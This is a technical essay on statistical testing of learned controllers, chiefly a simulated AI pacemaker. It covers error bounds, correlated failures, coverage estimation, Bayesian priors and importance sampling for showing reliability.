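An error-free run of 30 years is the shortest test that can support the claim, but a controller that only just meets the target of one error in ten years will usually fail it. Such a controller has a 5% chance of completing the 30 years without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller would have to average no more than one error in about 285 years, which is 28 times better than the target. Engineers who expect their controller to be only slightly better than required should plan a longer test that permits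 a few errors.

### Does fast simulation escape the classic objection?

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made the best-known argument against this kind of testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, or about one failure per 10 billion hours. If engineers tested a single copy in real time, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear, and with 10,000 copies running at once it would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could measure failure rates this low by testing.

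They also considered tests that run faster than real time. The expected wait for the first failure is then

*D* = *RK* ÷ λ

where *R* is the time it takes to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs the system receives per unit of time in normal use, and λ is its failure rate. With *R* at 0.1 seconds, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years. One that receives an input once an hour needs 31.7 years, and one that receives an input once a month needs only 16 days.

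Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help with real-time control. A flight computer needs at least about ten inputs a second, and engineers can't slow it down to make testing easier. Designers also tend to use all the computing power available, so a system with fewer inputs usually spends longer on each. Someone must also check whether each output was correct, which can take longer than producing it.

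These objections are weaker for a simulated pacemaker. The program doesn't have to run on the small chip implanted in the patient, and a desktop computer should be able to choose among three actions far more often than 35 times a second. Checking can also be quick, because a rule-based pacemaker running alongside the learned one can supply the correct action at each step. At a million steps a second, *R* is one microsecond, and 100 processors in parallel could complete the billion-hour test in about 44 days.

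At one microsecond per step, the simulation is 100,000 times faster than the test Butler and Finelli had in mind, so testing time is no longer an obstacle. They themselves write that engineers can measure even very low failure rates if the system is slow and the test is fast.

Faster simulation does not make the checker better at detecting errors. Ladkin and Littlewood say these formulas apply only if the checker detects every failure. If it catches only a fraction *d* of the errors, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (*dn*), so missing half of them doubles the bound. If the checker and the controller share a mistake, such as the missing refractory restart that Komp found in his model, no number of steps will reveal it.

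The simulated inputs must also match those the device will receive in use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that stops doing its critical job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The operating records look perfect because they contain no such combination, but the software will fail for a new user whose equipment occasionally produces it. Similarly, if a simulated heart never produces some rhythm, the run can't show how the controller handles that rhythm, whether it lasts 30 simulated years or 342,000. With a fast simulator, errors in the heart model will probably become a bigger concern than the length of the run well before it reaches a billion hours.

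Testing can work without such speed when the target is more modest. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Wright describe a nuclear reactor's shutdown system that had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The target could be this modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup that used no software. The operator could therefore aim to test the system on 5,000 simulated emergencies.

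### The chance of missing a fault

A fault in a learned controller is usually a situation in which its frozen policy chooses the wrong action. If that situation occurs at random in the simulator and causes an average of *r* errors an hour, a test of *T* hours misses the fault with probability e^(−*rT*).

| The fault causes an error | Chance that 2.8 hours miss it | Chance that 30 years miss it |
|---|---|---|
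| once an hour | 6% | almost none |
| once a day | 89% | almost none |
| once a year | 99.97% | almost none |
| once in ten years | over 99.99% | 5% |
| once in 100 years | over 99.99% | 74% |

The reported pacemaker run would probably have revealed a fault that occurred once an hour, but it had only about a one-in-nine chance of revealing one that occurred once a day.

A controller can also have many rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A 30-year test would miss any particular one of these faults more than 99% of the time. One such fault hardly matters, but 500 of them would together cause an error every ten years on average. The rule of three covers this case because it puts an upper bound on the total error rate, whether the errors come from one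 fault or from hundreds.

### Why the count restarts after a fix

Suppose the controller makes an error 20 years into a 30-year simulated run. If the engineers leave the controller unchanged, they can keep those 20 years and extend the test. With one error, the factor of 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so they need roughly 47 years in total with no second error. But if they decide to extend the test only after seeing the error, a bad controller has a second way to pass. A controller that averages one error every ten years would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

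The engineers will want to fix the fault, and a regulator may insist on it. The repaired controller is a different program from the one the earlier steps tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make software, and retraining a neural network carries the same risk. The simplest rule is to reset the count to zero and repeat the whole test.

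Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the count from zero after a failure can be too lenient. In the reactor case, their method requires 4,602 demands without a failure for 99% confidence. If the system fails on the 1,000th demand and the engineers repair it, the method requires another 5,635 failure-free demands, because an early failure suggests that the system was poor. If the system fails on the last of the 4,602 demands, the method requires only 2,033 more. They prefer a stricter rule that sets a target for future failure-free operation and makes the next test longer after every failure. One version of this rule requires another 4,627 demands even after a failure on the last one. None of these calculations allows for a repair that makes the system worse.

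Repeating the test also raises the chance that a controller passes by luck. A controller whose error rate is exactly at the limit passes a 95% test one time in 20. If its makers keep repeating the test without changing anything that affects the error rate, they have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. The same thing can happen if they train many controllers and report only the one that passed. A fast simulator makes this easier, since each attempt takes nine hours instead of 30 years. A report on an error-free run should give the number of earlier runs that failed and the number of controllers that the team tested. Each new attempt also needs new random heartbeats, because a controller retrained on the sequence it failed on may have learned to handle only that sequence.

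Engineers have tried to avoid restarting by predicting the latest version's reliability from the history of repairs. Butler and Finelli applied this idea to a program from an earlier experiment. Its chance of failing on an input was 98% after the first repair and less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach their target after 23 repairs. But at ten inputs a second, the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The more frequent faults tend to be found and repaired first, so each new one usually takes longer to find.

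## Does every step count as a separate test?

The bounds so far treat each step as a new trial, but a simulated heart doesn't present an unrelated situation every 28.6 milliseconds. The correct recordings of complete AV block that Komp and colleagues left out of their training data would all have been "exact copies of each other". In that state, the simulated heart gives the pacemaker nothing to respond to, so the pacemaker repeats the same sequence of paces and waits.

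The test results fit this description. If the same 35 steps repeated throughout a run of 50,000 steps, each chamber would receive either 1,428 or 1,429 paces, depending on where in the cycle the run began. The agent delivered 1,429 to the atrium and 1,428 to the ventricle, so it seems to have passed the same 35-step test about 1,429 times.

How much evidence the repeated cycles add depends on how the program picks its actions. If it always takes the most likely action, the second cycle can only show that nothing inside the program has changed since the first. If it picks actions at random, each cycle is a new draw, and 1,429 correct cycles put an upper bound of about one in 476 on the rate of faulty cycles.

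### Why errors cluster

A frozen controller that always takes the most likely action errs every time it meets a situation its policy gets wrong, and only then. The only randomness is in whether the simulated heart produces such a situation. Suppose the policy fails whenever a ventricular beat arrives in the last tick of the refractory period. A million-step run would reveal this fault only if it included at least one such beat. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many different situations the run reached.

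Neighbouring steps tend to involve similar situations. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues point out in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that the inputs to control software are physical quantities, which follow a continuous path. Salako and Zhao (2022) describe in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* how such a path can enter a region of inputs that the software handles wrongly and stay there. For example, a heart rate that drifts slowly into a range the controller mishandles may remain in it for many beats.

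A failure can also make the next one more likely, because it may corrupt the values a program has stored (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*). In a pacemaker, a missed pace could leave the timers in a combination that was rare in the agent's training.

### What bursts do to the bound

Suppose the controller makes *p* errors per step on average, in bursts of *m* errors on average. Bursts then begin at a rate of *p* ÷ *m* per step. If they are rare and start independently of one another, the chance of seeing none in *n* steps is about

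e^(−*np*/*m*)

Setting this to 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3*m* ÷ *n*

The bound on errors per step is *m* times weaker than the rule of three suggests.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model that leads to the same formula. It adds one number, *q*, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of *n* tests without a failure is then

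(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹

When *q* equals *p*, a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next step more likely, and the expression simplifies to the usual (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *q* is larger than *p*, failures come in bursts with an average length of *m* = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*).

For example, suppose the controller misses a pace and a strict checker counts an error at every tick until the next beat, one second later. Then *m* is 35 and *q* is about 0.97. For the 300,000 steps in the table, the bound rises from 10 to 350 errors per million steps, or from 1.3 to 44 an hour. The bound on bursts is still 1.3 an hour, or 30 a day, but each burst could now last one second instead of one tick.

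Whether to count errors or bursts depends on what the controlled system can survive. Strigini and Littlewood give the example of a spacecraft. If each error loses one photograph, the total number of errors matters. If the first error destroys the craft, only the time to the first burst matters. If the craft's inertia can carry it through a short lapse, both the frequency and the length of bursts matter. A pacemaker is closest to the last case, because many patients would tolerate one missed beat but could faint after several seconds without a heartbeat.

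An error-free run contains no bursts, so engineers can't use it to estimate *m*. They could instead measure how long the simulated heart stays in similar situations, or plant a fault in a copy of the controller and count the errors in each burst.

At the extreme, every later test has the same result as the first, so the chance of an error-free run is 1 − *p* however long the run is. Salako and Zhao calculate that software with a slightly more than 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each test could have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of them. The copied cycles of complete AV block come close to this extreme.

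They also show that an assessor with only a 5% suspicion that successive results are positively correlated can eventually lose confidence in the software as error-free tests accumulate. Under the most pessimistic beliefs that fit this suspicion, confidence first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long perfect record starts to suggest that the tests were too easy or that the checker was missing failures.

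The fall to zero depends on the assumption that the software certainly has a fault. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results in which the problem shrinks considerably once the assessor allows that the software may have no faults. A controller with a rule as simple as a basic pacemaker's could realistically have none, so a longer run need not reduce confidence in it, though the extra steps may add very little.

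### Step, cycle, run or patient

Engineers can reduce the dependence by counting in larger units. Strigini and Littlewood advise choosing stretches of operation long enough that, in real use, the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of the next. The pacemaker test has several possible units. In this test, a virtual patient is one fixed setting of the heart model, with its own conduction delays and recovery times.

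| Unit | Number in the test | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 steps has an error | Each tick is unrelated to the last |
| Cycle | at least 8,571 | 1 in 2,857 cycles has an error | Each heartbeat is unrelated to the last |
| Run from a fresh start | 6 | 39% of runs have an error | The starting states are a random sample |
| Virtual patient | 6 | 39% of patients meet an error within 24 minutes | The patients are a random sample |

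The last two rows assume one run and one virtual patient per disease state. They use the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), because the rule of three is too rough for six trials. Komp and colleagues chose the six disease states deliberately, so even the 39% bound may be too low for patients in general.

The cycle is probably a fair unit for counting tests of the controller. Strigini and Littlewood use the term "renewal point" for a moment after which a system's behaviour starts afresh as the same random process. Each beat is close to a renewal point for a pacemaker, because the pacemaker restarts its main timers then. If the agent acts only on those timers and the latest beats, it carries little over from earlier cycles. But the heart's rhythm carries over between cycles, so a fault that depends on the rhythm can affect many cycles in a row.

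A glucose controller does not reach such a point for hours, because insulin acts that long. The 17,640 nights simulated by Zhou and colleagues would therefore be better to count as tests than the five-minute steps, although nights from the same simulated patient share that patient's physiology.

Restarting the simulation from random states produces more independent trials for the same computing time. If the researchers had split their 300,000 steps into 300 runs of 1,000 steps, each from a different random state, and seen no errors, they could have claimed that at most 1% of such runs contain one. That limit is much lower than 39%, but it applies to runs of only 29 seconds, which are too short to reveal a fault that builds up over several minutes.

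Strigini and Littlewood describe a trade-off between short and long runs. Short runs require resetting the simulation often, with realistic values for every variable each time. Long runs provide few starting points, so if some conditions are much more failure-prone than others for unknown reasons, the runs may miss all the bad ones by chance. A mixture of many short runs and some long ones would address both problems.

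The random starting states must also be possible. If engineers set each timer independently, they may create combinations that no heart and pacemaker could reach, and an error there would be irrelevant to safety. Strigini and Littlewood suggest that the best way to get a telephone exchange into a realistic state may be to run it under load for a while. A pacemaker test could likewise begin with a random rhythm and start counting steps after the first few beats.

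### Which situations did the run reach?

Even 300 random starts could lead to the same few situations, so engineers also need a log of the cycles. For each cycle, it might record the ticks at which the atrial and ventricular events occurred and whether the device sensed or paced each one. Engineers would then count how often each combination appeared.

Komp kept a simpler log, recording each distinct change of state during the run, and assembled these changes into a diagram of the learned rule. To keep the diagram small, he reduced each timer to a single bit for whether it is running, which left about 20 states. The diagram shows which action follows each state but not how often the state occurred. Two beats that arrive at different points in a refractory period can also appear as the same state.

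With counts, engineers could estimate how much the run had missed. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If *f*₁ situations appeared exactly once among *n* observations, the chance that the next observation brings a new situation is about

*f*₁ ÷ *n*

The reasoning is that each situation seen exactly once would have been new if it had come last. Suppose a log of 8,571 cycles contained 60 situations that occurred only once. About 0.7% of future cycles, or one in 143, would then involve a situation the test had not covered. At 60 beats per minute, a patient would encounter one about every two and a half minutes.

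Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this estimate to fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. He treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and the test as an ecologist's survey. A week-long test of an image-processing library generated 973 million inputs without a crash and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths through the program. If a test finds no errors, any situation that causes one must be among those not yet seen, so Böhme uses the estimated share of unseen situations as an upper bound on the error rate.

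*f*₁ ÷ *n* is an uncertain estimate, not a 95% bound like the rule of three. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1 ÷ *n*. For 8,571 cycles, that means a typical error of at most about 1.1 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.7% in the example.

The result also depends on how much detail the log records about each situation. If it records only whether the device paced, *f*₁ soon falls to zero, which implies that no new situations remain to be found. The estimate approaches 100% if the log includes every timer and the whole previous minute, because almost every cycle is then unique. A useful description distinguishes situations only when the controller might behave differently in them.

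Dependence between cycles also distorts the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the heart enters a rare rhythm once and stays in it for five cycles. The log then contains five occurrences, so the rhythm adds nothing to *f*₁, even though the run met it only once. In *Next-token functional estimation*, Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) tested the estimate on a random process that tends to stay in its current state, and found that the error hardly changed as they collected more data.

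Nakul and colleagues correct for this by ignoring a short window of observations after each one when they check whether its situation occurs elsewhere in the log. With a window of at least five cycles, the first cycle in the rare rhythm counts as a surprise, because the check ignores the four that follow. Those four don't count, because the check still includes the first cycle, which came before them. The rare rhythm therefore adds one to the total, as it should. Nakul and colleagues also prove that no method can completely remove the error caused by dependence. For a broad class of processes, the smallest achievable mean squared error grows in proportion to how long the past continues to affect the process. Their method assumes that the process behaves the same way throughout, so engineers should apply it to each disease state separately.

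*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking estimates of this kind by repeating the calculation with a different sampling unit. For a pacemaker, engineers could estimate how much remains unseen using cycles as the unit, then again using whole runs. If the two estimates differ widely, neither is very trustworthy.

These estimates cover only what the simulator can produce. Böhme compares the limit to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. The pacemaker simulation left out noisy signals, so its log could not show that they were missing. Logging more steps also can't show whether the disease models resemble real patients.

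### One bound for six diseases, or six bounds?

The pooled bound of 1.3 errors an hour also combines data from six disease states. Each ran for 50,000 steps, or 0.4 hours, so the bound for any one of them is about 7.5 errors an hour.

Suppose the controller makes three errors an hour in periodic sinus arrest and none in the other five states. Its average over the test is 0.5 errors an hour, well below the pooled bound, but the error rate for a patient in sinus arrest would be more than twice that bound. The 24-minute run in that state would still have a 30% chance of being error-free.

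If all six bounds are to hold together, the usual correction divides the permitted 5% risk by six, which raises each bound to about 12 errors an hour. Without it, a team that published a bound for every disease state that passed would have up to a 26% chance of making at least one false claim. The team does not need the correction if it commits beforehand to claim nothing unless all six runs are error-free. A controller that exceeds 7.5 errors an hour in any state would then pass less than 5% of the time.

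The bounds per pace differ more between disease states, because some diseases require more pacing.

| Disease state | Paces delivered | Upper bound on missed paces |
|---|---|---|
| Complete AV block | 2,857 | 1 in 950 |
| Mobitz II block | 2,451 | 1 in 820 |
| Irregular ("stochastic") heart | 1,483 | 1 in 490 |
| Periodic sinus arrest | 1,481 | 1 in 490 |
| Premature ventricular contractions | 1,254 | 1 in 420 |
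| Healthy heart | 1,209 | 1 in 400 |

Complete AV block has the lowest bound, but its paces were all identical. The bound for the irregular heart is nearly twice as high, but its paces probably covered a much wider range of timings.

An overall rate depends on how much weight each disease receives. If a patient spends a share *w* of the time in each state, the average error rate is

λ = *w*₁λ₁ + *w*₂λ₂ + … + *w*₆λ₆

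The 2024 test gave every state a weight of one sixth. No real patient matches these weights, which would require spending four hours a day in complete heart block, four in sinus arrest, four with a healthy heart and so on.

The same test gives a different bound if the weights change. In the worst case, all the errors fall in the state where the patient spends the most time, so the bound is 7.5 errors an hour multiplied by the largest weight. The table below applies this to the controller that errs three times an hour, only in sinus arrest.

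| How the patient's time is divided | True errors an hour | Upper bound from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Equally among the six states | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 90% healthy rhythm, 10% sinus arrest | 0.3 | 6.8 |
| Half healthy rhythm, half sinus arrest | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Sinus arrest all the time | 3 | 7.5 |

For this reason, Strigini and Littlewood recommend keeping separate results for each mode of operation. Anyone who knows how a new user divides their time between modes can then calculate that user's average error rate without new tests, provided the rate within each mode stays the same.

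There is still a good case for pooling results across disease states. The pacemaker responds to beats and timers, not to the name of the disease, and the same combinations can occur in several disease states. If the agent mishandled the end of the AV interval, for example, the fault could appear in any state that requires ventricular pacing. An error-free run in Mobitz II block is therefore some evidence about sinus arrest, and calculating six separate bounds ignores that evidence.

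Strigini and Littlewood make a similar argument about telephone exchanges. Exchanges in different towns receive calls to different area codes, but the code is unlikely to affect whether a call fails, so engineers can pool the exchanges' results. Strigini and Littlewood insist that this assumption must be based on facts about the software, and they mention a possible exception in which two-digit and three-digit codes behave differently.

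The right error rate to use also depends on its purpose. A manufacturer that wants to predict the total number of errors across all its patients needs an average rate weighted by how common each disease is, while a doctor choosing a device for one patient needs the rate for that patient's disease. Strigini and Littlewood draw the same distinction between predicting total losses across many installations and licensing a single dangerous plant.

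Engineers can use the situation log to pool evidence without assuming that all diseases are alike. They can check which situations in sinus arrest also occurred in other disease states, and how often, and then pool the evidence for those they share. For situations found only in sinus arrest, the evidence is limited to 24 minutes of testing.

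## Can safety be shown with fewer steps?

Engineers who can't run a longer test can get more from a short one by combining its result with what they already know about the controller, or by concentrating the steps on situations that are likely to cause errors. Both approaches need assumptions that a long ordinary run does not, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Predicting from the run alone

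The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate, but a patient may prefer to know the chance that the next day will be error-free. Calculating that chance requires a Bayesian prior, a starting assumption about the error rate. Littlewood and Strigini begin with a flat prior, which treats every hourly error rate λ as equally likely.

If the true rate is λ, an error-free run of *T* hours has probability e^(−λ*T*). High rates therefore become less believable after such a run. Scaling the probabilities so that they add up to one gives a new distribution for λ:

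*T* × e^(−λ*T*)

The chance of a further *t* hours without an error is e^(−λ*t*) for any given rate. Averaging it over the new distribution gives

∫ *T* e^(−λ*T*) e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the formula gives one half, so after any error-free run the controller has an even chance of running without error for the same length of time again. The table applies the formula to the reported 2.75 hours of the pacemaker test and to a hypothetical 30-year run.

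| Further time without an error | After 2.75 error-free hours | After 30 error-free years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.75 hours | 50% | over 99.99% |
| One day | 10% | 99.99% |
| One week | 1.6% | 99.9% |
| One year | 0.03% | 97% |
| 20 years | 0.0016% | 60% |

For a 95% chance that a controller will run without error for a given period, it must first run without error in simulation for 19 times as long. A pacemaker that stays in a patient for 20 years would need 380 simulated years, or about five days of computing at a million steps a second.

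Littlewood and Strigini concede that the flat prior is rather unrealistic. It makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 errors an hour as likely as a rate between zero and one. Few engineers would believe that of a controller they had trained carefully. A more realistic prior would usually give better odds after the same run, but the improvement would come from the prior.

### The chance that the controller is perfect

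The flat prior also rules out a controller with no faults, which is a realistic possibility for a basic pacemaker. The prior spreads its probability over a continuous range of rates, so it assigns no probability to a rate of exactly zero.

Suppose an engineer believes before the test that the controller is perfect with probability *q*, and that otherwise it makes an error with probability *p* at each step. A perfect controller always passes a test of *n* steps, and a faulty one passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a controller is perfect, given that it has passed, is

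*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The table starts from an even chance of perfection, *q* = 0.5.

| If faulty, the controller errs | Chance it is perfect after 2.75 hours | Chance it is perfect after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| once an hour | 94% | almost 100% |
| once a day | 53% | almost 100% |
| once a year | 50.01% | almost 100% |
| once in ten years | 50.00% | 95% |
| once in 100 years | 50.00% | 57% |

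If the prior probability *q* that the controller is perfect is 0.5, the chance of 20 error-free years is at least 50%, compared with 0.0016% under the flat prior. Both calculations use the same 2.75 hours of testing, so nearly all of the difference comes from *q*.

An engineer therefore needs a good reason for choosing a particular *q*. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that good engineering practice is evidence for *q* because it aims to avoid, remove and rule out faults. This makes perfection more likely but doesn't imply any particular failure rate. For the pacemaker, the best such evidence may be the learned rule itself. Komp's diagram of the rule is small enough for an engineer to read through, though a formal proof would be stronger evidence.

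A training method's track record could help too. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper considers a method that has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects. Starting from ignorance about the method, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If eight controllers made by the same method were all perfect, the formula would give a ninth a 90% chance of being perfect. Komp's eight agents can't support that figure, because they all learned the same rules and nobody knows whether those rules are perfect. The agents also shared a simulated heart and a set of recordings, so one mistake there could have affected all eight. With only a few separate projects, the formula gives a lower chance, such as 80% after three successes.

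Doubts about the error checker limit how much confidence a test can give. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that these doubts had become more important as long simulated tests became easier to run. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the checker can't detect the controller's particular fault. A faulty controller would then have a 5% chance of passing even an endless test. If the chance of perfection before testing is *q* = 0.5, no number of error-free steps could raise it above about 95%.

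### Are informative priors candid or circular?

Statisticians disagree about how much outside knowledge to use when a test has found no errors. Winkler and colleagues want to use all of it, partly because no prior is neutral when the count is zero. Several "non-informative" priors are supposed to add as little as possible to the data. They give similar answers when a test finds a reasonable number of errors, but not when it finds none. For 350,000 error-free steps, a flat prior puts the 95% limit at 8.6 errors per million steps. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to rates near zero and one, and puts the limit at 5.5. Priors that give even more weight to these extremes can bring the limit arbitrarily close to zero.

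Their other reason is that people usually know something relevant already. For the new contrast agent, they took the old agent's risk of 15 in 10,000 as their starting average, assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below five times that, and fitted a smooth curve to both assumptions. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, they estimated the risk at 2.2 in 10,000, with a 95% upper limit of 11 in 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 180 in 10,000. They call their approach "candid", as opposed to "conservative".

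The objection is that a prior can assume the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer Bayesian methods themselves, give an example. An assessor has tested a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to show that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini looked for priors that would lead to this conclusion. One already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and another gave it 49.9%, so with either prior the test barely changes the assessor's belief.

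The contrast agent has a milder form of the same problem. Its estimated risk fell almost sevenfold, although 167 patients are too few to tell the two agents apart. The estimate fell this much because the fitted curve gives about a 73% chance that the new agent's risk is below 1 in 100,000, less than a hundredth of the old agent's. Neither of the two stated beliefs implies anything so optimistic, but the 167 patients without an event then seemed to confirm it.

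An informative prior is easiest to defend when it rests on a record that other people can check, as the old agent's risk did. A new kind of learned controller seldom has such a record. Its developers can still be open about their beliefs if they publish the prior and also report the result without it.

### Assuming the worst about everything else

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the few probabilities they can defend, such as a 50% chance that the controller is perfect, instead of specifying a full prior distribution. Many priors fit those probabilities. The assessor calculates the chance of future error-free operation under each and reports the lowest.

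For the pacemaker run, suppose the assessor's only stated belief is a 50% chance that the controller is perfect, and the question is whether it will complete another 2.75 hours without an error. The worst prior puts the other 50% on a single error rate. A very high rate would probably have caused an error in the test, and a very low one would be unlikely to cause one in the next 2.75 hours. The worst rate lies in between, at 7.7 errors a day, which gives an 83% chance of another error-free run. For the next 20 years, the worst-case chance of no errors is 50.005%, which is 0.005 percentage points more than the 50% the assessor assumed before the test.

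Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how much extra testing this caution requires. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as the reactor shutdown system described earlier, and aimed to show a 99% chance that it would handle its next 46 demands correctly. A flat prior requires 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the flat prior gives to three ranges of the failure rate: below 1 in a million, from there to 1 in 10,000, and anything higher. The worst prior that matches these probabilities requires 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many. Other targets and ranges required between about 39,000 and 52,000. The flat prior requires fewer demands mostly because of how it spreads probability within each range, even though it looks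 cautious.

Conservative inference can also make a test impossible to pass after a single failure. If the assessor has stated only a chance that the software is perfect, one failure rules that out. The worst-case chance of future success then drops to zero, and later successes can't raise it. To avoid this, the assessor needs further evidence that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

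There is also no single most cautious prior. Salako and Muhammad note that the worst prior for predicting the next 46 demands can differ from the worst one for bounding the failure rate. They add that to meet extremely demanding targets, an assessor would have to state beliefs strong enough to dominate the result. The assessor still depends on *q*, though the method makes that dependence visible.

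### Making dangerous situations more common

Most of the pacemaker test consisted of waiting in ordinary rhythms, and the beats most likely to confuse the controller may hardly have occurred. Engineers can also use importance sampling, in which they make dangerous situations more frequent in the simulated heart and then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the change.

If *f*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in the original simulation and *g*(*x*) is its probability in the altered one, each occurrence of *x* has the weight

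*w*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ÷ *g*(*x*)

The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the situations in which the controller erred, divided by the number of situations tested.

Suppose a ventricular beat arrives in the last tick of the refractory period once in 100,000 heart cycles. The engineers alter the simulation so that this happens once in 100 cycles, 1,000 times as often, and count each error at such a beat as 1/1,000 of an error. In 100,000 altered cycles, they will see about 1,000 of these beats. If the controller mishandles 20 of them, the estimated error rate in the original simulation is 20 × 1/1,000 ÷ 100,000, or one error in 5 million cycles. The original simulation would need 5 million cycles on average to produce one such error.

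The same reasoning works when the controller makes no errors. By the rule of three, *n* error-free cycles of the altered simulation limit errors at these beats to about 3 ÷ *n* per cycle. In the original simulation the beats are 1,000 times rarer, so the upper bound there is

3 ÷ (1,000*n*)

The 2024 pacemaker test had at least 8,571 cycles. An ordinary run of that length has a 92% chance of containing no such beat, whereas the altered simulation would produce about 86. If the controller made no errors, the bound would be one error of this type in 2.9 million cycles, or one every 33 days at 60 beats per minute. Even without a test, the beats are rare enough to limit such errors to one every 28 hours.

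This bound covers only errors in the chosen situation. Ordinary cycles make up 99% of the altered run, and they limit the error rate in ordinary situations to about 3 ÷ *n*, as in a normal test. The bound on the total error rate therefore doesn't improve. If engineers choose the wrong situation, the very low bound will apply to errors that the controller was never likely to make.

The factor of 1,000 must also hold for every situation in the dangerous group. If one kind of early beat becomes only ten times more frequent, the bound for errors at that beat is 3 ÷ (10*n*). A situation that never occurs in the altered simulation has no bound. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use similar weights to train robot controllers, and note that reweighting can't recover scenarios that were never selected. They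 let a learned risk model choose many of the scenarios, but mix in some from the original distribution so that every possible scenario can still be selected. According to *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026), somebody must also certify that a learned distribution covers the failures well enough.

Long runs cause a different difficulty, because the weight of a whole run is the product of the weights at each step (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If engineers made the heart's behaviour 1% more likely at each of 50,000 steps, the weight of the run would be about 1 in 10²¹⁶. With weights this extreme, a few runs can determine the whole estimate.

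Delecki and colleagues reduce the problem by training the altered distribution to depend on the current state, so that it concentrates disturbances where they matter most. In one experiment, a controller balanced a pendulum against random forces, and their program learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. All 200 ordinary simulations they plotted were safe, while 200 from the altered distribution included failures in both directions. For a pacemaker, engineers could similarly leave most steps unchanged and alter only the timing of beats near a deadline.

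### How much testing does it save?

Importance sampling saves the most simulation when engineers want to measure an error rate, which takes far more data than bounding one. As a rough guide, an estimate accurate to within 10% needs about 100 observed failures. With ordinary sampling, that takes 10^(*r*+2) simulations for a failure probability of 10^(−*r*), according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). Measuring an error rate of one in a million cycles would therefore take 100 million cycles.

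O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues tried the method on automated insulin delivery (*In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, 2018). They used a type 1 diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical trials and that ran 72,000 times faster than real time. They varied 61 physiological settings, the size of the evening meal and the length of the overnight fast for one child, one adolescent and one adult. A failure was a night in which blood glucose fell to 70 mg/dL or lower.

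They used the cross-entropy method, which works in rounds. In each round the program simulates a batch of nights, picks those with the lowest glucose and shifts the distribution towards them. With 100,000 simulations per patient, the altered distribution produced two to ten times as many low-glucose nights as ordinary sampling.

O'Kelly and colleagues report that their estimates needed about ten times fewer simulations. They also report that the variance fell by a factor of two to four, which would reduce the number of simulations only by the same factor. The two claims are compatible if the second refers to the standard deviation, which their chart shows, because a threefold fall in standard deviation is a ninefold fall in variance. Either reduction is useful but far smaller than the factor of 1,000 in the pacemaker example. The program also concentrated on one cause of low glucose, over-eating,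 so it may have neglected others.

A more recent study shows how the saving depends on finding failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, tested a conventional controller for a four-rotor drone. A million ordinary runs gave an upper bound of 1.43% on its failure probability. A million runs with importance sampling lowered the bound to 1.38%, close to the 1.37% they had estimated from 100 million ordinary runs.

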